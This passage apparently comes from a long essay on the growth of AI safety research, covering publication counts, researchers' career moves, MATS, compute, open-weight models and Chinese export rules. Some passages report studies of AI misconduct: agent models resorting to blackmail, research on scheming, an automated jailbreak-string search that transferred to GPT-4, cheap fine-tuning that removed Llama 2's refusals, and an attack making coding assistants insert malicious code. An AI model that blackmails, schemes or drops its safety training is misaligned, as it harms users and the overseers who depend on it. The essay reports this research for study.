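The doubling is uncertain because McAleese's newer data show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where his older data showed fewer than 50. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may therefore come from organisations he had overlooked. His newer data fit growth of 21% a year, or a factor of 1.8 over three years.

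McAleese's count also left people out. A researcher at the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded objected that McAleese was counting people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. McAleese had listed 10 people at that centre, and the researcher thought 18 was closer. Many Chinese groups were missing too. McAleese accepted that his method leaves out academics who work on safety part of the time. His count is too narrow to measure everyone working on safety, but that makes it more useful as a measure of the dedicated community.

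### Recruits, relabelling and work from the forums

The extra papers may have come from machine learning researchers who took up safety, perhaps only temporarily. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They found 9,634 authors whose papers in the sample were all purely about safety, but only 1,233 of them (13%) had more than one paper in the sample.

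That percentage is probably too low, because authors with several papers are more likely to have one that touches on ethics, which puts them in a mixed category. Among all 20,690 authors in the sample, 22% had at least two papers. Some of the others were students or recent arrivals who had not had time to write a second, and the data leave out ICML and NeurIPS for 2025. Without a similar count for another field, we also can't easily tell how unusual the figure is. But it is consistent with many contributors writing one safety paper among other projects and only a minority specialising in safety. A field can grow very quickly this way if a neighbouring field has plenty of people who already know how to do the work.

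Relabelling existing work as safety research would produce many of the same numbers. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded, for instance to cover less severe harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They think this has benefits and drawbacks, and do not judge whether it is progress. Using a model to apply one definition to every year should reduce the effect of this drift but not eliminate it, because authors may have learned to write abstracts that describe familiar work in safety terms.

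Authors could describe plenty of the work near the boundary differently. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and classed only 27% as safety themselves. They put 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning, including work on "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error while avoiding risky choices. Safe reinforcement learning is prominent in the literature that *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews, so a change of definition can move a whole line of research in or out of the field.

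Silva and Oduro's data are evidence against the crudest kind of relabelling, in which authors add a sentence about safety to an otherwise ordinary paper. A first pass kept any plausible candidate, and a second removed papers that mentioned safety only as a side note, reducing the total from 3,172 to 2,182. If more authors had been adding such sentences as the label became popular, the gap between the two counts should have widened. It stayed at about 1.5 to 2 percentage points of all accepted papers, while confirmed safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Most candidates failed the second pass in 2020, but by 2025 most passed it.

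This is useful evidence, although the second pass was the least reliable step. A second model agreed with it 85% of the time, but after correcting for chance, agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Safety does not seem to have grown by absorbing ethics papers either, since ethics kept a steady share of the total. Reliability research is a likelier source. If researchers were simply relabeling reliability work as safety, reliability's share should have fallen by roughly as much as safety's rose.

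Researchers who switched from image classifiers to chatbots are the hardest to classify. Many would probably have switched anyway, because the rest of machine learning was doing so, and in that sense their work is relabelled. But a paper that shows how to make a widely used chatbot give dangerous instructions can be useful to safety whatever its author's motives. In judging how fast a field can grow without a parent discipline, these researchers' motives matter less than the skills, jobs and equipment they already had.

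Some of the growth probably also came from safety researchers who used to publish on forums and began sending more of their work to conferences. An earlier count of alignment research found fewer than 20 forum posts and preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022, when the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers. Papers with a tracked safety connection rose 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, while staff would have risen less than fourfold at McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year. New grants and joint projects with universities could also explain that difference.

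Even so, work that moved from the forums into papers can explain only a limited part of the total. Most people who used to publish on the forums would have had some link to a safety organisation or funder, and papers with such a link made up about a sixth of the 2026 total. Most of the other papers came from elsewhere in machine learning, through some mixture of recruitment and relabelling that these counts cannot separate.

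### A broader definition

ETO defines safety much more broadly, to include any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real conditions. That covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing of deployed systems and user training.

ETO counted about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research. Its latest data, for 2019 to 2024, credits American authors with 11,829 articles (21% of the total) and China with 6,772 (12%), which puts the total at about 56,000. The three-conference dataset contains 585 safety papers for the same six years. Differences in definition explain only part of this nearly hundredfold gap, because ETO also covers far more publications.

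Under the broader definition, AI's expansion also accounts for more of the growth. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, and ETO's *Research Almanac* puts the growth of all AI research at 132%. The number of safety articles therefore grew by a factor of 4.15, the product of 2.32 from AI's expansion and 1.79 from safety's rising share of AI research. On a logarithmic scale, expansion accounts for 59% of the growth, almost twice its share in the conference data.

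Some of this difference comes from the years covered, because safety's share of conference papers rose most after 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, machine learning's expansion accounts for about half of the growth in the conference dataset as well. But the broader field also includes work that was growing before most people had heard of AI safety. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of an earlier study, robustness and interpretability research began growing faster around 2017.

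According to ETO's figures by country, output grew even more slowly in the United States, by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Chinese output grew by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%. The most productive organisations are large universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and technology companies, as one would expect if much of this work is ordinary machine learning research relevant to safety.

ETO treats all its numbers as estimates. Its analysts trained a classifier to imitate their judgements, using keywords, year of publication and other clues. If the classifier learned to treat a recent date as a sign of safety research, it would exaggerate the growth. Under ETO's guidelines, papers are also less likely to count if their main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research. Much agent foundations work fits that description, so even this very broad count probably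 misses much of the field.

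## Researchers who moved from other fields

Most researchers who have recently published safety papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation, and many of them probably knew machine learning long before they wrote about safety. Such researchers can reuse a lot from their earlier work. Suppose, for example, that someone who has spent five years training image classifiers wants to find out whether a language model changes its answers to agree with the user.

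She downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips her group already owns. She writes a few thousand questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user hints at a wrong answer, then writes a script to compare the replies. If the hints lead to more wrong answers, she trains a copy of the model on answers that stay correct despite the hints and tests it on new questions. She already knows how such experiments go wrong, so she keeps test questions out of the training data, repeats the run from different random starting points, and suspects a bug when a result looks too good. Then she writes a paper for a conference where she has published before.

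She still has to learn about language models, whose answers can change with small differences in wording, and about earlier research on them. She also has to learn which failures matter. Safety researchers care about a model that agrees too readily partly because it might also tell people what they want to hear about its own mistakes. MATS expects applicants to know the main arguments about AI risk already. Someone can read these in a few weeks, but learning to judge which experiments would help settle them probably takes much longer.

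In summer 2026 MATS scored applicants for its experimental projects with a formula that gives some idea of how much each skill counts:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,(0.50\,L + 0.30\,W + 0.20\,M) + 0.15\,P$$

Here $R$ is research skill, $L$ is machine learning engineering, $W$ is other software engineering, $M$ is mathematics and $P$ is soft skills. The multiplier $m$ is 1 for applicants whose experience directly matches the projects they applied to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant who scores 80 out of 100 for research skill gets 40 points for it with matching experience, 34 with adjacent experience and 24 with distant experience. Machine learning engineering carries 17.5% of the total weight and mathematics 7%. The weights and multipliers are only the organisers' judgement about who will do well, but they put a newcomer from a distant field at a clear disadvantage.

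A machine learning researcher can also try safety work without giving up much. For winter 2027, MATS offers 12 weeks with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, and up to $16,000 a month for computing power for technical projects. If it goes badly, she can still publish her other papers at the same conferences, and many of the same companies hire for both kinds of work. Among scholars in the summer 2023 programme, 41% told MATS they might otherwise have worked at a technology company.

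Some people have gone back. Alumni who answered a 2024 survey by MATS included a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics and a doctoral student who had taken an idea from the programme back to his university. At least two alumni had joined the Anthropic team that does the initial training of its models. The move also had drawbacks. One alumnus thought that leaving for a while had slightly hurt relations with a doctoral supervisor, and another would probably have become a better engineer without the move. A third had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

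### What changing field normally costs

In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists' new work departed from their earlier work, the less impact it had. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, note that researchers who moved also had less success getting published. Hill's team found support for the explanation that expertise, reputation and professional contacts are hard to carry into a new field. The image researcher in the example keeps most of each. She still knows how to train networks, reviewers at the same conferences may know her earlier papers, and she can keep working with the same people.

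A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data behind this result but questioned the use of journals rather than fields, and thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The choice of journals matters for AI safety because a researcher who takes up safety and keeps publishing at the same conferences may seem hardly to have moved, even if her question is entirely new.

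Established scientists are expensive to redirect. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States. Scientists can send the NIH their own ideas at any time, but it also sets aside money for calls on particular topics. Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied. Across 20.2 million pairs of scientist and call, the average chance that a scientist would answer a given call was about 1 in 1,800.

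Scientists valued a project one standard deviation closer to their past work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints an early version of the abstract, which puts the price of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. That is a small change in topic. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers illustrates it as roughly the difference between moving to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Most of the response came from very close matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

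The fourfold figure doesn't carry over directly to machine learning. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas machine learning researchers can use the same chips to run an image classifier or a chatbot. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps in neglected areas, so part of the extra money may have compensated scientists for taking on an unattractive topic rather than for switching fields. AI safety was probably unattractive too when most academics thought it fringe, but the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra has since described it to Transformer as a "super, super hot topic". Myers also found that targeted grants may attract scientists productive enough to make up for the NIH's extra spending.

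Changing subject seems to carry a much smaller penalty at the start of a career. Xiang and colleagues analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of these, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject. After the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and other differences, an average change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points against a base rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower had about the same effect. Students who had changed subject also took longer to finish, with a graduation rate 10.7% lower at any given time. But they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

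Admissions committees had rejected a larger share of the applicants who were changing subject, so those who enrolled may have been unusually strong, and the full disadvantage of changing subject may be larger than these figures suggest. Before adjustment for grades and other factors, applicants making a short move were 1.43 percentage points less likely to be admitted than those who stayed in their subject, and applicants making a long move were 1.17 points less likely. The gap between those two figures is within the margin of error, so the distance of the move made no clear difference.

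A letter from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. Xiang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the effect was statistically significant under two of their measures of distance but not under the main one. This result fits Hill's explanation, since a recommender lends an applicant some of the reputation and contacts that she lacks.

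This evidence suggests that a new field will get most of its established researchers from neighboring fields, and that a donor will need a lot of money to attract them from more distant ones. That supports the middle form of the claim about AI safety. Students and recent graduates are a partial exception, because they can come from more distant fields at modest cost if the new field has people to teach them.

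### Where the dedicated community came from

The 2024 survey of the first four MATS programmes drew 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 20% had a doctorate, 40% had at most a master's degree and 40% had at most a bachelor's. In the summer 2023 programme, 13% of scholars had a doctorate and another 10% were studying for one. So MATS recruited mostly people early in their careers, for whom the studies of changing fields predict a small penalty. Few of them can have been the experienced machine learning researchers described in the inheritance argument, though many may have known how to program and train models.

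Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or the control of AI systems, including 29% who did so independently. People whose careers in safety had gone well may have been more likely to reply. The true figure would be about 36% if none of the alumni who did not reply worked in the area, and about 90% if all of them did. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS while it was raising money, put the share of pre-2025 alumni working on AI safety at 80%. That is possible, but the survey alone cannot confirm it.

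A survey of MATS alumni in late 2025 drew 123 replies. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme achieved. The results are more useful as evidence of how the programme helped than of how much. Respondents credited it with better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Much of what they gained was therefore reputation and contacts, which people normally lose when they change field.

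AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues, whose company favours neglected approaches, suspect that people prefer work in which progress is quick, measurable and prestigious. Someone who arrives with machine learning skills has another reason to prefer evaluations and interpretability, because she can start at once.

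A forum post will reach few professors who write an occasional safety paper and never read the forum, and the MATS surveys exclude them by design. The surveys therefore describe the people most committed to the field but provide little information about the researchers who write most of its papers.

AI safety drew people from physics and mathematics as well as machine learning. One research manager at MATS has a background in plasma physics and worked on fusion power before turning to AI policy. An alumnus in the 2024 survey had organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. These examples cannot show how common such moves are, but physicists have changed fields before, and Xiang and colleagues mention those who helped to launch molecular biology. A physicist who joins an interpretability project brings her own mathematics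 and habits of measurement, but she still uses machine learning's models and software. AI safety can therefore borrow machine learning's tools even when some of its researchers come from other fields.

### Many applicants and few experienced mentors

Applications to MATS have grown much faster than the staff of safety organisations. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for 120 places with 100 mentors. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and about 600 people then applied to particular mentors. About 1 in 18 of the original applicants received an offer.

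Mentors may not be the bottleneck. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for 223 scholars between them, but MATS expected only 80 places. A shortage of willing mentors cannot explain that gap, so the programme's own capacity must have been part of the problem. MATS has since begun running three programmes a year instead of two.

However, some willing mentors lack experience. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The least helpful mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or had done less mentoring before, while the most helpful had both time and experience, and several worked at leading AI companies. Funding can add places within months, but newcomers take years to become experienced mentors.

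Machine learning departments supplied some of the missing supervision. A professor of natural language processing already knows how to train students and judge experiments on language models, so she can supervise a thesis on interpretability without retraining. Saphra and Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, describe how demand for advisers pushed some of these professors to embrace mechanistic interpretability. A field that can't draw on professors from a related one has to train its own supervisors before it can take many students.

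### Rediscovery and insularity

Newcomers can learn to use a tool much faster than they can learn what others have already done with it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language-processing researchers complain that trainees in mechanistic interpretability often ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. The muddled credit for activation patching is an example.

Some rediscovery does little harm. An experiment on a small model may take only days, and a second group that independently gets the same answer has at least checked it. Missing a warning is more serious, because newcomers can build on meaningless results, as can happen when they use probes without proper controls. Rediscovery also makes a field seem to grow faster than its knowledge does, since each reinvented method can produce a new paper.

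Critics also argue more broadly that safety researchers listen too much to one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. A 2025 paper described in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper warns that people who already fear scheming may be too ready to see it, and notes that a small, closely connected group writes most of the papers reporting it. It calls for stricter evidence because it treats the risk as serious.

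David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities did not publish at machine learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The second reason is awkward for the argument that AI safety inherited its people and methods from machine learning, because some of the field's most committed members had not learned one of that discipline's basic skills.

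The usual reply is that a close community works faster. Alex Altair, who recently chose researchers for Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier, because he had to vet a stranger from scratch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

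Hobbhahn's point is strong for a test of a new model, because the results may be out of date before a conference accepts the paper. It is weaker for a claim that models scheme, because a mistaken interpretation could misdirect research for years, and an outsider may be the most likely to notice the mistake. Altair's way of saving time also disadvantages people from other fields, who start as strangers to almost everyone in AI safety. MATS introduces some of them to other researchers, and 63% of alumni in the 2024 survey had met a research collaborator there, but it has to reject most applicants.

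## Computing power and open models

A researcher who wants to test whether a language model agrees too readily with its users can download a model in an afternoon. Somebody else has already paid to train it, which took far more computing power than her experiment will. The downloaded model is in effect stored computing power, and she can reuse it as often as she likes.

### Training once and running many times

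A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with some text to predict what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone runs the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training includes the same work, but the computer must also calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. The totals are therefore roughly

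$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{run}} \approx 2NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text and $T$ is the number of tokens the researcher runs through the finished model.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Training it takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

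operations. A study that runs 100 million tokens through it, enough for 200,000 exchanges of a few hundred words each, takes

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, or 60,000 times fewer.

These figures match Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in July 2023. Meta reported that training took 184,320 hours of work by A100 chips, a type common in data centres at the time, so a single chip would have needed 21 years. At the same efficiency, one chip could finish the study in about three hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training would cost about $370,000 and the study about $6. Generating text is usually less efficient than training because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the study would take little more than a day.

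Dividing the two formulas cancels the number of parameters and leaves a ratio of $3D/T$. The saving therefore grows with the amount of training text, and developers now use much more of it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 35 times as many as for Llama 2 7B. Running 100 million tokens through it takes $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about 465,000 times fewer than training.

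Memory is a bigger obstacle than the number of operations. A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory even if it uses few of them at a time. Llama 2 7B fits easily on one chip. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 would need thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working space. A university group may have enough processing power for an experiment on such a model but no machine that can load it.

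A downloaded model is also less useful for studying training. If a researcher suspects that a model deceives people because of something in its original training text, she may need to change that text and retrain the model from scratch, but developers who release the parameters often keep the text private. She can still train a finished model a little further at low cost. In one project on the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster, a few hundred dollars of further training cut the rate at which Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1%.

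A trained model is also much easier to share than the enriched uranium the Manhattan Project produced. Each extra kilogram of uranium took more separation work, whereas thousands of research groups can copy the same model almost for free.

### How much safety research needs the newest models

Cheap copies would help little if safety researchers needed the most capable models, since companies keep most of those closed. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the need for safety research on frontier models was a major reason it existed. Some critics reply that researchers can do most of the important work with theory or older models, and that more capable systems add danger without helping much.

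A September 2026 study tested these views on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6, rated how much each contribution's central result depended on frontier models. It scored 477 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

| What the central result required | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
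| Only smaller, older or specialised models | 248 | 52.0% |
| Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones improved the work | 157 | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

A paper that used a frontier model went in the last row only if no weaker model in the work showed the same result. In a set of experiments from 2025, models acting as a company's agents resorted to blackmail. The researchers tested several of the best models then available, but DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model below the frontier, also blackmailed in 79% of the main trials, so the study put this work in the third row. OpenAI's work on training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers went in the last row because the result came from o1, its most advanced reasoning model at the time, and no weaker model in the work showed it.

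So 64.4% of the contributions needed either no model or one below the frontier. Among the 96 scored papers in the top quarter by citations per year, that share fell to 44.8%, and the share that needed a frontier model rose to 7.3%. That is only seven papers, out of thirteen in the whole sample. Citations are a poor measure of importance, and a paper about a famous new model may attract more of them for that reason alone.

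Companies that build frontier models contributed to 36.3% of the work with known author affiliations, and to 52.0% of the highly cited part of that work. But in the study's assessment, only 6.1% of their contributions needed a frontier model, compared with 1.1% of everyone else's.

Dependence on frontier models varied a lot between subfields. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% of contributions benefited from stronger models but didn't need them. Work on controlling and monitoring models that might misbehave had the largest share that needed a frontier model, 8.9%, which makes sense because a weak model has little ability to get around supervision. In interpretability, 86.5% of contributions needed no frontier model and gained little from one. The same was true of all 43 contributions in theory and agent foundations, most of which needed no model at all.

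The study had usable information on which models researchers used for 330 contributions. Nine in ten of these used at least one open-weight model, with 64.2% using both open and closed models and 25.8% using only open ones. Another 8.2% used only closed models through a company's paid interface, and 1.8% used only a company's internal models. Highly cited contributions more often used both open and closed models (72.0%) and less often used only open ones (12.9%).

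Using both kinds lets a researcher develop a method on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 when they searched automatically for strings of text that make a model ignore its safety training. The search required access to the model's internal calculations, so they ran it on open models. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4.

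The share of contributions that needed no frontier model and gained little from one fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, and has stayed between 61% and 65% since. The most likely reason is that capable chat models became available, and researchers could study them or use them to generate test questions and grade answers. The sample may exaggerate the change, because it includes older work only if a reviewer in 2023 or later still thought it worth listing.

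The checks on these figures were weak. The author classified only ten contributions by hand and agreed with the language model on five. All five disagreements were about whether stronger models had improved the work, and in four of them the language model rated the work as more dependent on stronger models than the author did. The 32.9% in the third row is therefore probably too high. None of the ten contributions needed a frontier model, so the hand check provides almost no evidence about the study's main finding. At a rate of 2.7%, a random ten would include none about three times in four.

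In a second, more reassuring test, the author had the language model classify the same 100 contributions under three versions of the instructions. The model put 5% in the last row under the version with the loosest standard for dependence, and none under the other two. The share needing a frontier model seems small under any reasonable reading, at least in published work. Companies' unpublished research is the most likely place to find work that depends on their newest models.

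Most safety research has needed models from machine learning, but seldom the newest ones. Only about one contribution in eight could have been made without any models. This is good evidence that safety researchers depend on existing models, but not that those models caused the field's rapid growth. The timing of Llama 2's release fits a causal role, since it came out in July 2023, shortly before safety papers at the three largest conferences rose from 101 to 370 in a year. But ChatGPT had attracted wide attention only a few months earlier, and a single increase is not enough evidence to separate the effects of the two.

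The study is also weaker evidence than it may seem that safety research doesn't need progress in capabilities. "Frontier" meant the best models at the time, so the standard rose every year. A researcher who used Llama 2 in 2024 was working well below the frontier, but in early 2020 nobody had a chat model that good. Most safety researchers would still have plenty to work on if frontier development paused today, but a pause in 2019 would have left them without the models that much of their later work depends on.

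### Shared computing

Donors and governments have tried to provide computing power for researchers who have too little. The Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, offers free use of a cluster of 256 A100 chips, with staff to help. The cluster has supported dozens of papers, including one on a simple lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie, and another on a test of whether AI agents deceive people or seek power in text-based games. But by September 2025, the centre was accepting new outside applications only from researchers who already had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

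This cluster is useful mainly because open models exist. At the rate Meta reported, the cluster's 256 chips would need 30 days to train Llama 2 7B. Training Kimi K2 would take them almost three years, even if they had enough memory. In an hour, however, they could run about 80 studies of 100 million tokens each on Llama 2 7B. A donor can buy a cluster of this size fairly easily, but could not cheaply replace the models that researchers run on it. In 2025, frontier developers were already using around 400 times as many chips for a single training run.

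The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), addresses the memory problem by letting researchers share both chips and models. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, for example to record and then change what happens at one layer of a model. Her software turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which has already loaded the model across many chips. NDIF runs the experiment and returns the results. She doesn't need her own copy of the model, and other people can use NDIF's copy too.

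The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the NDIF service, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois, provides computing power through its DeltaAI cluster. The models listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* range from GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, to Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model would need eleven 80-gigabyte chips.

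Researchers without such a service tend to study much weaker models. For a conference poster, *NDIF*, the project's team surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% gap between the models that researchers commonly analysed and frontier systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. The team has an interest in showing that its service meets a need, and a small model is often the right choice for working out a mechanism in detail. Still, the result agrees with the September 2026 study, in which most interpretability work used models below the frontier. Researchers may be studying small models partly because they cannot afford to run larger ones, in which case the low dependence on frontier models reflects scarcity as well as choice.

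The American government also runs a much broader scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides researchers and students with computing power, data, software and models. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, with contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. NDIF uses some of these resources, and another team used them to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. But NAIRR serves all of American science, and the projects NSF highlights also include identifying farm pests and planning treatment for cervical cancer. The number of teams therefore does not show how much of the computing power goes to safety.

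All three schemes are small compared with the companies' own resources, but they supply enough computing power to use a model somebody else has trained, which takes comparatively little. That suits most of the work in the September 2026 sample, but does little for researchers who want to study how a frontier model's behaviour develops during training.

### What companies can withhold

Researchers outside the company that built a closed model can usually query it for a fee, but they can't look inside it. They may also be unable to repeat an experiment after the company updates or retires the model. If they download a model, they can run exactly the same version years later.

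David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Some think their work is less relevant without that access. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. This belief may therefore draw more people into companies than the actual difference in access justifies.

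Working inside a company does not guarantee computing power either. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never gave it anything close to 20%.

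OpenAI said the team's work would continue across its other research groups. But the episode shows a weakness of borrowed infrastructure. A company buys chips to build and sell products, and safety researchers have to compete with those products for computing time. OpenAI's promise was public and specific, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. Researchers also couldn't hold on to a share of future computing power as they can a model they have already downloaded.

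### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are now close enough to the frontier for most purposes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as a given open model on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level. The best closed model scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

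The figure depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Earlier open models' gaps at release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

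A gap of three or four months matters much less for safety research than these comparisons may suggest. Researchers commonly study models far weaker than the best open ones, because large models are hard to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few academic groups can set aside for one experiment. Many researchers are therefore limited by hardware rather than by the supply of open models.

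### Reliance on Chinese models

The best open models mostly come from China, so their supply depends partly on the Chinese government. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a policy that was still unsettled in August. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for openness and sharing, but also for security and control.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Their draft, *Announcement No. 48* (2026), exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

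According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, the restrictions would cover a large model that met any one of three conditions: at least $10^{26}$ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Training Kimi K2 took about one thirty-fourth of that many operations. Its successor, Kimi K3, has more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has fewer but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects the exemption to protect K3 and V4-Pro because their developers have already published them.

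The exemption alone may not cover a new model, because the model is not public before its release. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, approved almost as soon as they apply. Xie and Huang (2026) report this in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The draft controls do not cover the use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid interface. These terms are generous, but the government could stop issuing licences automatically.

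Early signs suggest that releases will continue. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state media. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on the date it had promised, nearly three weeks after the draft appeared. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) still warns that Beijing has made clear it could cut off the supply, and that this might hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than China's own AI industry.

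The damage to safety research would probably be smaller, at least at first. Researchers could keep using the models they had already downloaded, and other people could keep sharing copies. Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, had more than 2 million in 2025, though many are modified versions of others (Hugging Face, 2026). Anyone who needed a newer model could use Ergo, which in early December was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi. But Amazon had released Ergo only on 1 December, and the best American alternative before that was weaker. If Chinese releases stopped, American companies would also face less competitive pressure to publish their own models, and the gap could widen.

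## Software, benchmarks and preprints

When safety researchers took up language models, machine learning developers had already written excellent software for training and running them. The developers had written far less for looking inside the models, so safety researchers built some of that software themselves.

### Activation patching

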